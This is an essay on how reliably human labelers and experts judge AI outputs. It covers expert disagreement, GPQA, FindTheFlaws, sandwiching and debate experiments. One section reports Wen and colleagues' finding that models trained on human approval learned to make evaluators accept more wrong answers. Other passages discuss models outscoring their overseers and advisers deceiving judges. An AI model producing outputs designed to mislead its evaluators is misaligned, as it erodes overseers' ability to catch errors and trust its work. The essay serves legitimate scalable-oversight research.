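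Four people judged each pair in MultiPref. On 11 percent of pairs, some labelers strongly preferred one answer while others strongly preferred the other. This rate combines all four labelers, so it can't show whether the more educated ones noticed more mistakes. Even a difference between the more educated labelers and the rest wouldn't show that. In about a tenth of the disagreements that Zhang and colleagues examined, labelers differed partly over how technical an answer should be. If the more educated labelers preferred more technical answers, they would differ from the others without being more accurate. To test whether education helps, a researcher would need pairs in which one answer contains a confirmed error, sorted by how much knowledge it takes to see the error. The researcher would then compare the two groups at each level.

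### When experts disagree with each other

A serious objection to audits is that experts may disagree among themselves, so a labeler who differs from one expert may share the opinion of another. The survey *Bridging the Gap* (2023) warns that different groups of experts may not agree, and several of the studies above found such disagreement. For *A Needle in a Haystack*, three researchers in language generation scored the same 40 summaries that labelers scored in the second stage of screening. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance, no two of these experts got above 0.27, while the best-matched pair of labelers reached 0.55. Comparing the best pairs favors the labelers, because twelve people form 66 pairs and three people form only three, but the result still doesn't support the idea that experts naturally agree. In *Diverging Preferences*, the researchers who sorted disagreements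 by cause agreed with one another only moderately, at just under 0.6 on the same type of scale.

The objection is strongest when labelers must choose the better of two acceptable outputs, though they can appear to do quite well on such comparisons. In *The Viability of Crowdsourcing for RAG Evaluation*, Gienapp, Hagen and colleagues (2025) had 420 people from Prolific compare answers to search queries, with five labelers judging each pair. People and a language model had written the answers from passages found by a search system. The labelers had approval rates above 99 percent and at least 500 completed tasks. The researchers rejected anyone who worked implausibly fast but did not require a screening test. When they compared a sample of the results with expert judgments, they found no evidence that labelers had systematically failed at the task.

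That result is reassuring about the questions the researchers asked, such as which answer is easier to follow, covers more of the topic or explains things in more detail. A careful reader can judge these from the answers alone. The researchers left out factual correctness and consistency with the sources because judging them would have required comparing each answer closely with its sources. The labelers took an average of 25 minutes for 15 pairs, or 100 seconds per pair. In that time they had to read two answers of roughly 250 words each and respond to seven questions, which left no time to look anything up. The audit therefore supports using lightly selected labelers for many close comparisons, but not for those that demand expertise.

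An expert may also disagree with people who agree with one another. In *Agreement Is Not Quality* (Liu, Esbenshade and colleagues, 2026), three coders with backgrounds in education classified 2,560 messages that teachers had sent to an AI system. They could give each message any number of 72 codes, such as "grading" or "unit planning." The coders weren't judging model outputs, but their preparation resembled a good labeler training program. They held three rounds of discussion to align their understanding and wrote rules for borderline cases.

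The researchers measured overlap by dividing the number of codes that both coders assigned by the number that at least one of them assigned. If one coder chooses "grading" and "unit planning" and another chooses only "grading," the overlap is 0.5. The average was 0.52 between two people and 0.30 between a person and one of five language models. This would usually be taken to mean that the models were much worse than people at the task.

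A researcher with a doctorate in education and experience as a schoolteacher then compared pairs of code sets without knowing who or what had produced them. In the 515 pairs that set a person's codes against a model's and in which the expert had a clear preference, the expert chose the person's codes 51.5 percent of the time. For some codes, the expert more often sided with the models even though the people agreed fairly well with each other. When only one set included the code for language arts skills, the expert endorsed it 61 percent of the time if a model had applied it and 30 percent if a person had. The pattern was reversed for other codes, such as the one for teaching material adapted to pupils at different levels, where the expert endorsed 86 percent of the human applications and 27 percent of the models'.

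Liu and colleagues conclude that the coders had sometimes agreed on an interpretation that was too narrow. This is plausible, since discussions meant to produce agreement can also spread a mistake, but the evidence for it is limited. The study used only one expert, and the researchers acknowledge that another might have sided with the coders. Half of the codes had 18 or fewer disputed cases. The overlap between people on language arts skills was only moderate (0.48), so the expert was not overruling a unanimous group on each message. The study shows that agreement among coders doesn't guarantee one expert's approval, but it can't show whether the coders or the expert were closer to the truth.

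Some disagreement comes from the instructions. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (Nakamura, Tan and Yean, 2026) repeated classification tasks from 14 political science studies with three doctoral students, 165 online workers and 13 language models. People and models tended to disagree about the same texts, and when the researchers clarified one vague set of rules, agreement rose both among the doctoral students and between them and the models. The online workers also disagreed most on the texts that divided the others, but overall they agreed with the doctoral students less often than the models did. The researchers had predicted this because such workers have less incentive to pay attention. An auditor who finds that labelers differ from experts should first check whether the experts differ from each other on the same items. If they do, the rule may need fixing before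 anyone can say who made a mistake.

Agreement can also rise because people take the same shortcut. *Evaluating LLM-corrupted Crowdsourcing Data Without Ground Truth* (Zhang, Pang and colleagues, 2025) studies workers who copy answers from a language model instead of doing the task. It cites an estimate that as many as 40 percent of Mechanical Turk workers had done so on a summarization task. Two labelers who consult the same chatbot will tend to give the same answers, including the same wrong ones, and may agree more closely than two honest labelers would. The paper proposes getting the model's answers to the same questions and then measuring how much workers agree beyond what those answers can explain. This can expose people who simply copy, but it doesn't show whether the remaining judgments are correct.

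### Which findings rest on checkable errors

Disagreement among experts matters much less when an audit depends on something other than their opinion. The table lists the standard each audit used.

| Audit | How the labelers were selected | Standard | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues, *A Needle in a Haystack* | Screening test of three summaries, then an hour of scoring | Median score of an expert panel | Correlation of 0.03, interval −0.61 to 0.65 |
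| Hosking and colleagues | Platform record, no test | Researchers' own check of 300 examples per error type | Labelers missed factual errors and inconsistencies, more so in authoritative outputs |
| McAleese and colleagues, "flawless" answers | OpenAI's working labelers, selection not described | Another labeler's review of a problem named by a model | 24% of flagged answers marked down, against 6% in a recheck without critiques |
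| McAleese and colleagues, inserted bugs | Same | A bug that someone had added and described | Models caught substantially more than labelers |
| McAleese and colleagues, competition code | Same | Automated tests | Labelers' accuracy fell as difficulty rose |
| Gienapp and colleagues | Platform record and minimum time, no test | Expert judgments on a sample, facts excluded | No evidence of systematic failure |
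| Liu and colleagues | Three trained coders | One expert's blind preference | Human codes preferred in 51.5% of decided pairs |

The two experiments on code with known faults are the most reliable, because whether a solution passes its tests or a labeler mentions an inserted bug doesn't depend on anyone's opinion. Hosking and colleagues' findings are also fairly reliable. A skeptic could repeat their check by comparing each output with the request to see whether it changed a figure, and by looking up most of the factual claims. The recheck of flawless answers is less reliable, because a labeler had to decide whether each problem was real and how much it mattered. But each judgment concerned a specific alleged fault, which another person could verify.

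The results of the remaining audits depend on what the experts preferred or how they used a scale. A different panel of experts might not have produced the near-zero correlation in *A Needle in a Haystack* or the even split in Liu and colleagues' study.

*A Needle in a Haystack* describes its screening test in full, but it measured correctness by a disputable standard and with very wide margins of error. The audits with firm standards examined labelers who had taken no test, or whose test OpenAI did not describe. They show that attentive and experienced labelers can miss real errors, particularly when the errors are subtle or the writing is confident. None of these audits measured whether people with higher screening scores would miss fewer errors.

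## How accurate capable non-experts are on expert-level questions

McAleese and colleagues used automated tests, rather than anyone's opinion, to check whether a labeler had picked the working program. An answer key serves the same purpose for questions about science, medicine or law, as long as the key is right. Many participants in studies that use such keys were highly educated, well paid and given plenty of time. Most took no screening test, but their results suggest how accurate general ability can make a labeler.

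### Skilled people outside their own field

GPQA is a set of very hard multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry that Rein, Hou and colleagues published in 2023. They wanted questions that an able person could not answer by searching the web. In one, the test-taker must pick the energy difference that would let a physicist clearly distinguish two energy levels. Each question has four options, so guessing would score 25 percent.

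David Rein, GPQA's lead author, described how the questions were written and tested in a 2024 post for NYU. A specialist wrote each question, and another specialist in the same field tried to answer it. The writer could then revise the question once before one more specialist tried it. Three non-experts also attempted each question. *GPQA is not a reasoning benchmark*, a commentary published by From the New World, describes them as skilled PhD candidates from other fields. They could use the web, and the researchers offered them large bonuses for correct answers. In his rough cost breakdown, Rein allows 15 minutes for a specialist's attempt and 20 for a non-expert's, but the non-experts spent more than 35 minutes per question on average.

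With that time and help, the non-experts got 34 percent right, while specialists got 65 percent. If a person either knows an answer or guesses blindly, those scores correspond to knowing about 12 percent and 53 percent of the answers. These estimates are rough because people can often rule out an option or two, and a well-written wrong option can attract more people than random guessing would.

In a quarter of the cases where a specialist's answer differed from the question writer's, the specialist explicitly said they had made a mistake. One wrote that they had been careless on a quantum computing question and had started calculating when they could have eliminated the wrong options. Counting these answers as correct raises the specialists' score to 74 percent. The higher score is useful for estimating how many questions are sound, but the lower one is a better guide to labeling, because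 a careless mistake still produces a wrong label even if the labeler would admit it afterwards.

The non-experts could read closely and were trying hard, which is most of what a short screening test can detect, so they would probably have passed HREF's ten easy pairs. Their scores on questions outside their fields therefore support the separate-knowledge model of labeling skill over the one-skill model, at least for questions that require specialist training. The *From the New World* commentary makes the related argument that GPQA measures highly specific expertise, because the benchmark is designed to be too hard for generalists.

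### How the choice of questions lowers the score

The writers set out to produce questions that non-experts would fail, so the 34 percent score partly reflects their success. This also limits what a developer can conclude from it.

The selection is even stronger in GPQA Diamond, the 198-question subset that model developers usually report. A question was included only if two specialists answered it correctly, or if one did and the other made a clear mistake. According to Vals AI, a company that evaluates models, at least two of the three non-experts also had to get it wrong. Even very capable non-experts therefore could not score above one in three on this subset. Three people who guessed on every question would be expected to score 17 percent on the questions that passed this filter, and three people with a true accuracy of 34 percent would be expected to score about 20 percent.

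Artificial Analysis' *All evaluations* page attributes the 34 percent to the Diamond subset, but the filter used to select that subset rules out a score that high. Rein's post gives the specialists' 65 percent for the complete set of questions, and the non-experts' 34 percent almost certainly applies to that set too. LabIndex, an online index of benchmarks, puts specialists' accuracy on the Diamond questions at 81.3 percent. The filter raised specialists' scores and lowered everyone else's because the researchers used their answers to choose the questions, so a new group of specialists would probably do worse.

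Many labeling tasks that require expertise are much easier than GPQA questions because a search can settle them, as it would in the warfarin comparison. GPQA excludes such questions by design. Its results show how people perform at the hard end of the range, where searching helps little, so they don't estimate how often labelers misjudge medical answers in general.

### From answering a question to judging two answers

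GPQA's participants chose among four options, whereas a labeler usually compares two complete answers. This difference raises accuracy in some ways and lowers it in others.

Reducing the choices to two answers raises a guesser's expected score from 25 to 50 percent, but labelers' accuracy also depends on which wrong answer remains. The comparison is easy if almost nobody believes that answer, but labelers may do worse than chance if it is the one most people find tempting. Language models are trained to produce plausible text, so their wrong answers are more likely to be tempting than absurd.

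Checking an answer can be easier than finding one, which should help labelers, but only if they have something to check the answer against. Someone who couldn't solve an equation can substitute the proposed solution and see whether it works. But someone who doesn't know which formula gives the distance between energy levels can confirm that a model's arithmetic is correct and still miss that it used the wrong formula.

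Models' answers also come with explanations, and labelers can learn enough from a sound one to recognize the right answer, or reject the right answer because of one that is fluent but faulty. In Hosking and colleagues' experiments, labelers missed more errors when the writing sounded authoritative.

Working conditions probably lower labelers' accuracy, because few labelers have 35 minutes and a large bonus for each judgment. The labelers whom Gienapp and colleagues studied took less than two minutes per pair. The mix of questions raises accuracy, because ordinary users rarely ask anything as hard as a GPQA question.

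No one has measured the size of these effects on the same people, so researchers can't reliably infer how accurately non-experts judge comparisons from their 34 percent score on GPQA. Researchers have to measure that accuracy directly.

### How well experts find errors in long solutions

*FindTheFlaws* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025) presents five datasets. Each pairs difficult questions with long solutions, some correct and some flawed, and records experts' assessments of the solutions.

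- **Adversarial MedQA** has 319 medical exam questions with answers by a version of GPT-4. Two doctors reviewed each answer.
- **CELS** has 452 model-written arguments about contract law, evidence law, surgery and the grammar of Lojban, an artificial language. The reviewers included six American attorneys and the chair of the committee that defines Lojban, and they judged every sentence.
- **GPQA Diamond Plus** adds a correct and a deceptive solution to each of 191 GPQA questions. Twenty specialists, 17 of them with doctorates, checked the solutions. They tried to make the deceptive ones subtle enough to fool a non-expert who had time to search the web.
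- **Modified TheoremQA** has 95 questions, largely on mathematics and science, with errors that a model inserted and the researchers reviewed.
- **Python650** has 648 programming problems. Half come with a working program and half with one that contains a bug, which automated tests confirmed. Two programmers reviewed each program.

For some of the datasets, Recchia and colleagues compared one set of expert judgments with another. The table shows how often experts classified a solution or sentence correctly and how many of the flawed ones they caught.

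| Task | Whose judgments | Classified correctly | Flawed items caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| Programs (Python650) | One programmer | 98.4% | 97.8% |
| Lojban sentences | One expert | 92.3% | 86.7% |
| Surgery sentences | Majority of three clinicians | 91.1% | 89.7% |
| Law sentences | One expert | 89.5% | 81.6% |
| Medical exam answers | One doctor | 57.7% | 44.4% |

The scores for sentences are somewhat inflated because Recchia and colleagues left out sentences on which the original reviewers had disagreed. Those reviewers agreed on 80 to 84 percent of sentences, depending on the subject.

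The programmers did best and had the best means of checking. They had to give four test cases that a good program passed, or one that a bad program failed. One program was supposed to print the heights of the three tallest of ten mountains, but it skipped any height equal to the one before. A model's explanation described the skipping as harmless. Both programmers saw that if two of the top three mountains were equally tall, the program would print only two heights. In a study by McAleese and colleagues, OpenAI's labelers compared programs without being able to run the code, and they became much less accurate as the problems got harder. The problems differed, but the contrast fits the idea that judging is easier than solving when people can test an answer.

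Doctors did worst, scoring 57.7 percent. They accepted 92 percent of the correct answers but also 56 percent of the flawed ones. A person who rejected every answer would have scored 72 percent, because 160 of the 222 answers in this comparison were flawed. The doctors who first annotated the dataset could use the web and reported spending a median of 29 minutes per question. Each matched the exam's answer key on between 51 and 59 percent of questions, where guessing among the five options would give 20 percent.

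Recchia and colleagues deliberately chose hard questions. GPT-4 failed four-fifths of them, and the answers did not appear on the first page of a Google search. The exam is American and many of the doctors were British, so some of their apparent mistakes may be legitimate differences of opinion, since medical practice varies between countries. Even so, the results strengthen the case for testing specialists too.

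A small change in instructions may have mattered as much as differences in training. Partway through, the researchers told the doctors that the model did badly on these questions. One doctor, who had worked on the whole dataset, then matched the answer key 58 percent of the time, up from 46 percent, and agreed with the model less often. The other doctors as a group did not improve. Practice or chance could explain the change, but this doctor may have been trusting the model too much before the warning. If so, part of the problem was too little willingness to doubt a good explanation, which a screening test could measure by including confident wrong answers.

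In *FindTheFlaws*, Recchia and colleagues tested no non-experts, so the paper can't show how accuracy rises with expertise. The closest evidence comes from its nine doctors, among whom a surgical resident and a doctor who had not yet completed registration tied for the second-highest agreement with the answer key. Each of them answered only 35 questions, so this is weak evidence about seniority.

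A developer could still use material like this to build a harder screening test. Candidates would see solutions with confirmed errors and have to say where each goes wrong, which is much harder to guess than a choice between two answers. Rein's breakdown implies about two hours of paid time per GPQA question at nearly $100 an hour, so 30 such questions would cost a manageable $6,000 or so before the developer discarded any bad ones.

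### Passing on one model's outputs and judging the next

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, chose their evaluators much as developers choose labelers. For a reading task, they hired 45 native English speakers through Upwork, mostly teachers, writers, editors and college students. After each person judged ten practice items, the researchers dropped those whose accuracy was too low, especially those who simply agreed with the model, and kept 35. For a programming task, they hired 20 people, mainly students of computer science or electronic engineering with Python experience. After ten practice programs, they dropped those who were careless or appeared to be copying answers from ChatGPT, and kept ten.

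In the reading task, an evaluator saw a long passage, a question with two possible answers, and a model's argument for one of them. The wrong answer was the one people had chosen most often when answering the original four-option question. Evaluators had three minutes to decide which answer was correct, and earned twice as much if they were right. In the programming task, evaluators had ten minutes to decide whether a program worked, and could write and run their own tests.

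The researchers then trained the models to win approval. For the reading task, they used two reward models, one trained on people's judgments of this task and another on general preferences between chatbot answers. For programming, they used an automatic check of whether a program passed two simple tests as a substitute for approval. Evaluators judged outputs from before and after this training without knowing which was which.

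| Task and training signal | Judgments that were wrong, before and after | Wrong outputs approved, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Reading, task-specific approval | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Reading, general preferences | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming, substitute for approval | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Training made the models barely more accurate, but it made evaluators considerably less accurate at judging their outputs. In one version of the reading task, evaluators did worse than chance. Between 71 and 90 percent of evaluators, depending on the task, made more errors after the training, so a few gullible people don't account for the decline. Evaluators also didn't put in less effort, since they used the full three minutes for reading and slightly more time than before for programming. When Wen and colleagues instead trained the models on whether their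 outputs were correct, evaluators' approval of wrong outputs rose much less.

A passing score on a screening test may therefore apply only to the kind of output in the test. If a test required 14 correct judgments out of 20, an evaluator with the average accuracy on the programming task would pass about 56 percent of the time on programs from the earlier model and about 12 percent of the time on programs from the later one. A developer that screened labelers only once, on outputs from an old model, would have no way of noticing this drop in accuracy. The labelers' agreement with one another might not fall either.

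OpenAI's practice of mixing new test problems into each round of labeling for PRM800K would be a better safeguard if the problems came from the current model and the researchers could find the right answers without relying on their own impressions. Wen and colleagues note that developers who spot-check outputs are human too, so the same outputs could mislead them.

The size of the effect might be different in production. The models were small, and the reading task was hard mainly because evaluators had only three minutes to read passages averaging about 5,000 tokens, or several thousand words. The task didn't require specialist knowledge, since people without a time limit had set the answer key. This objection applies less to the programming results, because those evaluators had more time and the tools to check, and their errors still rose by almost half.

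Wen and colleagues did not report whether the people who did best on the ten practice items also did best afterwards. Reporting this for each model would have made their study a direct test of screening's validity, though a small one because they had already removed the weakest candidates.

### Models that outscore the people judging them

The human scores on GPQA date from 2023, and models have since passed them. The UK AI Security Institute's *GPQA* page records 92.9 percent on the Diamond questions for Google's Gemini 3 Pro in December 2025, and OpenAI reported 96 percent for GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. *FindTheFlaws* shows a similar change in finding errors. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026) tested newer models for a later version of the paper. The best model identified the same error as the original annotator in 80 percent of the flawed medical answers, compared with 34 percent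 for doctors. Another language model judged whether two descriptions matched, which may have favored the models, but the gap is large.

Labelers may be judging answers from a model that knows the subject better than they do. Suppose a specialist gets 80 percent of a set of questions right, the model gets 96 percent right, and their mistakes are independent. When only one of them is right, it is the model about six times out of seven. A labeler in the specialist's position who marked down every answer they disagreed with would mostly be marking down correct ones.

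The labeler's task is then to recognize the rare cases in which the model is wrong, rather than to know the answer. GPQA did not measure that skill, and neither did the developers' published screening tests, except perhaps PRM800K's. Labelers may do this better with help from another model, which sandwiching experiments test. A model that scores high on multiple-choice questions may also give worse advice in an open conversation, where the user may leave out an important fact and the model has no list of options to choose from.

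### When the answer key is wrong

Rein expected some GPQA questions to contain mistakes, and estimated that up to 26 percent of the full set might be faulty. He based this on how often specialists agreed with the question writers, after allowing for mistakes the specialists had acknowledged. The Diamond questions should have fewer mistakes, though two specialists can still agree with the writer for the wrong reasons.

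The quantum computing question on which a specialist admitted carelessness was one of the faulty ones. It misused a technical term, and one of its formulas was wrong. The second specialist pointed out the misused term, but only after the single round of revision. A physicist later told Rein that the intended answer was still recognizable. This kind of mistake does little harm to a screening test, because a knowledgeable candidate can work out what the writer meant, but an answer key that marks the wrong option as correct does more harm.

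High scores on a faulty test can also be misleading. LabIndex cites an estimate by Epoch AI, a research organization, that about 8 percent of the Diamond questions may be invalid. If a model answered every valid question correctly and guessed on the rest, it would score 94 percent. A score of 96 percent could mean that fewer questions are invalid, or that the model had seen some of the answers in training. Rein suggests that models may also learn to predict the mistakes question writers make. Human candidates could do the same if they practiced on a developer's old tests.

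Other difficult benchmarks have had more serious problems. *Humanity's Last Exam* is a set of 2,500 expert-vetted questions across many subjects. An analysis titled *About 30% of Humanity's Last Exam chemistry/biology answers* found that published research directly contradicted the answers to 29 percent (± 3.7 points) of the text-only questions in those two fields. The exam's reviewers did not have to fully verify a question writer's reasoning if that would take more than five minutes. Much like hurried labelers, they had a confident explanation in front of them and too little time to check it.

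Mathematics benchmarks also contain errors, although their answers are easier to verify. In June 2026, Epoch AI corrected errors in 42 percent of the problems in FrontierMath, its own benchmark of advanced problems. Models' scores rose, but their rankings stayed broadly similar (Backlist, *FrontierMath v2 audit fixed errors in 42% of problems*). If screening tests behave in the same way, a test with a flawed answer key could still rank candidates in roughly the right order, but its cut-off score would mean little. Errors matter more in a short test than in a large benchmark, because two or three bad items can decide who passes.

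Selecting hard questions tends to select flawed ones too. Suppose the answer key is wrong for 5 percent of 1,000 questions, and a developer keeps only the questions on which a strong model disagrees with the key. A model that is right 85 percent of the time will get about 140 of the 950 correctly keyed questions wrong. It will also disagree with the key on perhaps 45 of the other 50, usually because the model is right. Almost a quarter of the questions kept would then have a wrong key. Recchia and colleagues chose most of their medical questions this way, and on 97 of the 319, neither doctor gave the answer in the key. They marked those 97 as unreliable and excluded them from their results.

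Developers could use the pattern of candidates' answers to find flawed test questions. Stanford AI Lab's *Fantastic Bugs* describes a statistical method that flags questions with unusual response patterns, has a language model review them, and sends those that still look flawed to experts. Across nine benchmarks, up to 84 percent of the questions the method ranked as most suspicious were flawed. In a screening test, a suspicious question might be one that otherwise strong candidates miss more often than weak ones. The developer would need answers from many candidates, including some who know the subject, since answer patterns can't reveal a mistake that everyone shares.

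## Sandwiching experiments with non-expert judges

The non-experts who attempted GPQA questions could search the web but had no other help. In a sandwiching experiment, researchers measure non-experts' accuracy on hard questions, then measure how much it changes when a model helps them.

### How the design works

Ajeya Cotra, an AI safety researcher, proposed sandwiching in 2021. Researchers choose a task on which a model is more capable than non-experts but less capable than experts. The non-experts try to get reliable work out of the model. They can question or retrain it, but they can't consult experts or anything experts have written. Once the non-experts are satisfied, experts check the result. If it is poor, the researchers change the method and start again. The aim is to find a method that works without the expert check, so that people can use it on models that know more than any expert.

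One of Cotra's examples was getting medical advice from GPT-3, which had memorized more medical research than any clinician, along with much outdated and mistaken writing. People with no medical training would have to get only sound advice from it, without consulting a doctor or a medical book. A labeler judging the warfarin comparison has a similar problem, but usually can't question the model.

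Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022), in *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*, made the design simpler to run. Their participants could chat with the model but not retrain it, and an answer key replaced the experts. Later studies have mostly used answer keys too. Researchers can then measure the accuracy of people alone, of the model alone, and of people with the model's help. A screening test for labelers who work without help should predict the accuracy of people alone. Comparing the other two shows whether people add anything to the model's own answers.

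### Exam questions and timed reading

Bowman and colleagues used two sets of four-option questions. MMLU's questions come from practice tests for school, university and professional exams, and QuALITY's are about stories of around 5,000 words. Participants had five minutes per QuALITY question, too little time to read the whole story. Surge AI, a data-labeling company, recruited, qualified and trained five people for each task. Each person answered 100 questions while chatting with an Anthropic model, then another 100 without it. They could not search the web in either condition.

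| | Exam questions (MMLU) | Timed reading (QuALITY) |
|---|---|---|
| People alone | 57.2% | 48.6% |
| People alone, answers combined | 66.0% | 50.0% |
| Model alone, asked directly | 57.2% | 59.2% |
| Model alone, best method | 65.6% | 66.9% |
| People with the model | 75.4% | 76.8% |
| People with the model, answers combined | 78.0% | 86.0% |
| Experts, published estimates | 90.0% | 93.5% |

With the model's help, people scored about ten points higher than the model's best result and 18 to 28 points higher than they had alone. However, their confidence on the exam questions rose from 54 to 80 percent, somewhat above their accuracy. When the combined answer had the highest possible confidence, 99 percent, it was right only 81 percent of the time.

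These figures leave out one participant from each group of five. Working alone, the one left out of the exam group got 84 percent of the questions right, while the other four averaged 57 percent. The one left out of the reading group got 89 percent right, compared with an average of 49 percent for the rest. Bowman and colleagues removed them because the design requires participants who lack something the model can supply. The researchers could not fully rule out cheating, but thought the two were unusually good at trivia and speed-reading.

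A developer hiring labelers would want to find people like these two. Surge's qualification process had admitted all ten participants, so it did not separate the two from colleagues who were 27 and 40 points less accurate. People who meet the same entry standard can therefore differ greatly on hard questions. The process didn't necessarily fail, since Surge may only have been looking for careful, reliable workers.

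### Where the improvement came from

Participants said they asked the model for individual facts before asking for an answer, or asked whether each option was true or false, restarting the conversation between options. If these tactics exposed the model's mistakes, people without the relevant knowledge could supervise a model that has it.

*Confirmation bias* (Recchia, Mangat et al., 2025), which has the same lead author as *FindTheFlaws*, offers a simpler explanation. The researchers obtained the original conversations and counted the messages participants had sent before each of 399 answers to exam questions. Participants sent an average of 4.5 messages before a correct answer and 5.6 before a wrong one, and each additional message was associated with 7 percent lower odds of being right. Participants were also less accurate when they had restarted the conversation at least once.

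They then repeated the analysis on 400 answers from a replication. The pattern was stronger, with 3.6 messages before correct answers and 5.8 before wrong ones. On the reading questions, they found no relationship in either dataset.

They inferred from this that participants may have answered the exam questions they knew and accepted the model's answers on the rest. This strategy would score higher than either the person or the model alone as long as the two knew different things, even if the person never noticed a mistake in the model's answers.

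By a rough calculation, this strategy could account for the whole improvement on the exam questions. If people either know an answer or guess among four options, a score of 57.2 percent means they know about 43 percent of the answers. If they copy the model on the rest, and it gets 57.2 percent of those right, as it did overall, they would score 75.6 percent. Participants actually scored 75.4 percent. For the reading questions, the same calculation gives 72 percent, about five points less than participants scored. They may have caught some of the model's mistakes there, because they could ask it for a quotation and find it in the text.

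The calculation probably overstates what copying can achieve, because the model is likely to do worse on questions that people find hard. The message counts are also weak evidence, because people send more messages when a question is difficult, so long conversations could be associated with wrong answers even if the questioning helped. The reanalysis therefore shows only that the original results don't establish that cross-examination worked, not that it failed.

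If the improvement came from combining two sources of knowledge, it should shrink as models learn more of what people know. A labeler's knowledge of warfarin, for example, adds little if the model can already answer questions about the drug accurately.

### When participants know less than the model

For their first experiment, Recchia and colleagues wanted questions that participants would know little about, so they used two-option questions on contract law, evidence law, medicine and Lojban grammar. They recruited 192 people on Prolific with approval rates of at least 97 percent and replaced anyone who rushed or misunderstood the instructions. Each person got four questions, exactly three of which GPT-3.5, an OpenAI model, had answered correctly. Participants gave a first answer, questioned the model for as long as they liked, and then gave a final answer. They were not allowed to search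 the web.

The participants' first answers were 55 percent accurate, barely above guessing. After talking to the model, they reached 71 percent, significantly below the 75 percent they would have scored by copying its original answers. They had also received written advice based on tactics that participants in the earlier study found useful.

A few participants reached the right answer although the model's original answer was wrong. The researchers read 72 such conversations. In 20 of them, the model had simply switched to the correct option. In 40, participants had exposed a contradiction, combined information from several replies, or both.

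Half the participants read arguments from the model for both options before questioning it. This did not significantly raise their overall accuracy, but they were more accurate than the others when the model's original answer was wrong. The researchers had not planned that comparison, so it needs repeating.

### Why research made people more confident in wrong answers

The second experiment gave people more time and let them search the web. The researchers hired 106 freelancers through Upwork who had completed a small version of the task and seemed committed and cooperative, but did not require them to have done it accurately. Over several weeks, each freelancer answered 48 two-option questions on law, surgery and translation into Lojban, for $17.50 per question. They gave a probability for each option, revised it after reading an answer from GPT-4, and revised it again after researching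 the question online for about 20 minutes. They knew that the model was right most of the time but not always. Its actual accuracy was 75 percent.

Final accuracy was 74 percent. A second group also received a model-written list of things to look up and scored 73 percent. Participants became more confident in the model's answer after their research, even when it was wrong. This was also true of participants who earned an extra $15 for each correct answer. Research raised confidence less when the model was wrong, so participants were finding some of the evidence against it, but not enough to change their minds on average.

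The researchers' explanation is confirmation bias, the tendency to seek and favor information that supports one's existing beliefs. An answer can contain several true statements and one serious mistake, and each true statement a labeler confirms may make the whole answer seem more reliable. A labeler checking the ibuprofen answer could look up whether ibuprofen relieves headaches, whether people should take it with food, and whether the dose is normal. All three searches would support the answer, and none would reveal the interaction with warfarin.

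Another ten people did the same task with web search but without the model's answer. They averaged 73 percent, so seeing the answer of a model that was right three-quarters of the time made little difference. Individual scores varied much more. Two of the ten scored 90 and 88 percent, more than any of the 106 people who saw the model's answers, and two scored only 50 and 58 percent.

If everyone were equally accurate, luck alone would give scores on 48 questions a standard deviation of about six points. The two groups that saw the model's answers had standard deviations of four and six points, so their scores show no sign of real differences in ability within either group. The group without the model had a standard deviation of 12 points, but it had only ten people, who were not part of the random assignment. This is weak evidence that a labeler's own ability matters more when the labeler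 works alone, and that a developer who shows everyone the same model's verdict may remove the differences a screening test is meant to find.

### Whether ability tests predicted accuracy

The first of these experiments also provides direct evidence on whether a general test predicts accuracy on hard items. After the main task, participants took four tests without the model's help. One measured numeracy, with questions such as how many heads to expect in 1,000 coin flips. In another, participants judged whether conclusions followed from their premises. The third was the Cognitive Reflection Test 2, a set of short questions with tempting wrong answers. The fourth was a long puzzle about moving blocks on a grid.

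Numeracy scores and logical reasoning scores had weak but statistically significant correlations with accuracy on the main task (0.25 and 0.15, respectively). The other two tests showed no significant relationship with accuracy. None of the test scores was a significant predictor when the researchers added them to their statistical models of how participants' answers changed.

Nobody had to reach a minimum score on these tests to take part in this study, which avoids a common problem in checking a test's validity. The researchers had planned to recruit people who had already taken a reasoning test, but they opened the study to others and moved the tests to the end because so many people dropped out.

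Its main limitation is that each person answered only four hard questions. If people's true accuracy had a standard deviation of ten percentage points, a score on four questions would have a reliability of about 0.17, and an observed correlation of 0.25 would correspond to a true correlation of about 0.6. If true accuracy varied more, the true correlation would be lower. Numeracy could therefore be a fairly good predictor or a poor one. The result also concerns accuracy after people had talked to the model, and a numeracy test is quite different from a set of comparisons that researchers have labeled.

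In the second experiment, experience in law, medicine or invented languages did not significantly predict how much probability participants gave to correct answers. This is limited evidence against hiring specialists, because only 16 participants reported professional experience in medicine and 10 in law. The analysis also looked for an effect across all the questions, although a doctor's training would mainly help with the roughly one quarter that were about surgery.

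No other result in this section compares people's scores on an entry test or on easy items with their accuracy on hard items.

### Debates with human judges

In a debate, two people or models argue for opposite answers and a judge decides who is right. Supporters of the method hope that an opponent will point out mistakes the judge would have missed.

The first experiments with human judges found no benefit from showing them debaters' arguments. In *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions*, 14 experienced writers read long stories and argued for either the correct answer or a tempting wrong one, supporting each argument with short extracts from the text. The 194 judges, all Mechanical Turk workers, had 90 seconds with the story. They were least accurate with the story alone and most accurate with the story and the extracts. Adding the arguments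 did not improve accuracy further. Judges who took longer on average were no more accurate, and neither were those who mistrusted the arguments.

An ordinary preference comparison resembles this setup. The labeler has limited time to compare two outputs, each of which presents a case without replying to the other. The writers also earned a bonus whenever a judge picked their answer, much as RLHF rewards a model for outputs that labelers prefer. Labelers may therefore miss what is wrong with a bad answer even when they see it next to a good one.

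In *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions*, Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022) added a round of counter-arguments. Judges did about equally well with and without the debate.

Later experiments had better results with judges who couldn't read the story at all. In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023), human debaters who had read the text argued in front of judges who had not. Judges were right 84 percent of the time. With a single adviser, who argued for the wrong answer half the time, they were right 74 percent of the time, and dishonest advisers deceived them in 40 percent of cases. When models did the arguing, debate had no advantage: judges were right 78 percent of the time with debate and 80 percent with a single adviser. The models were poor at answering their opponents' points.

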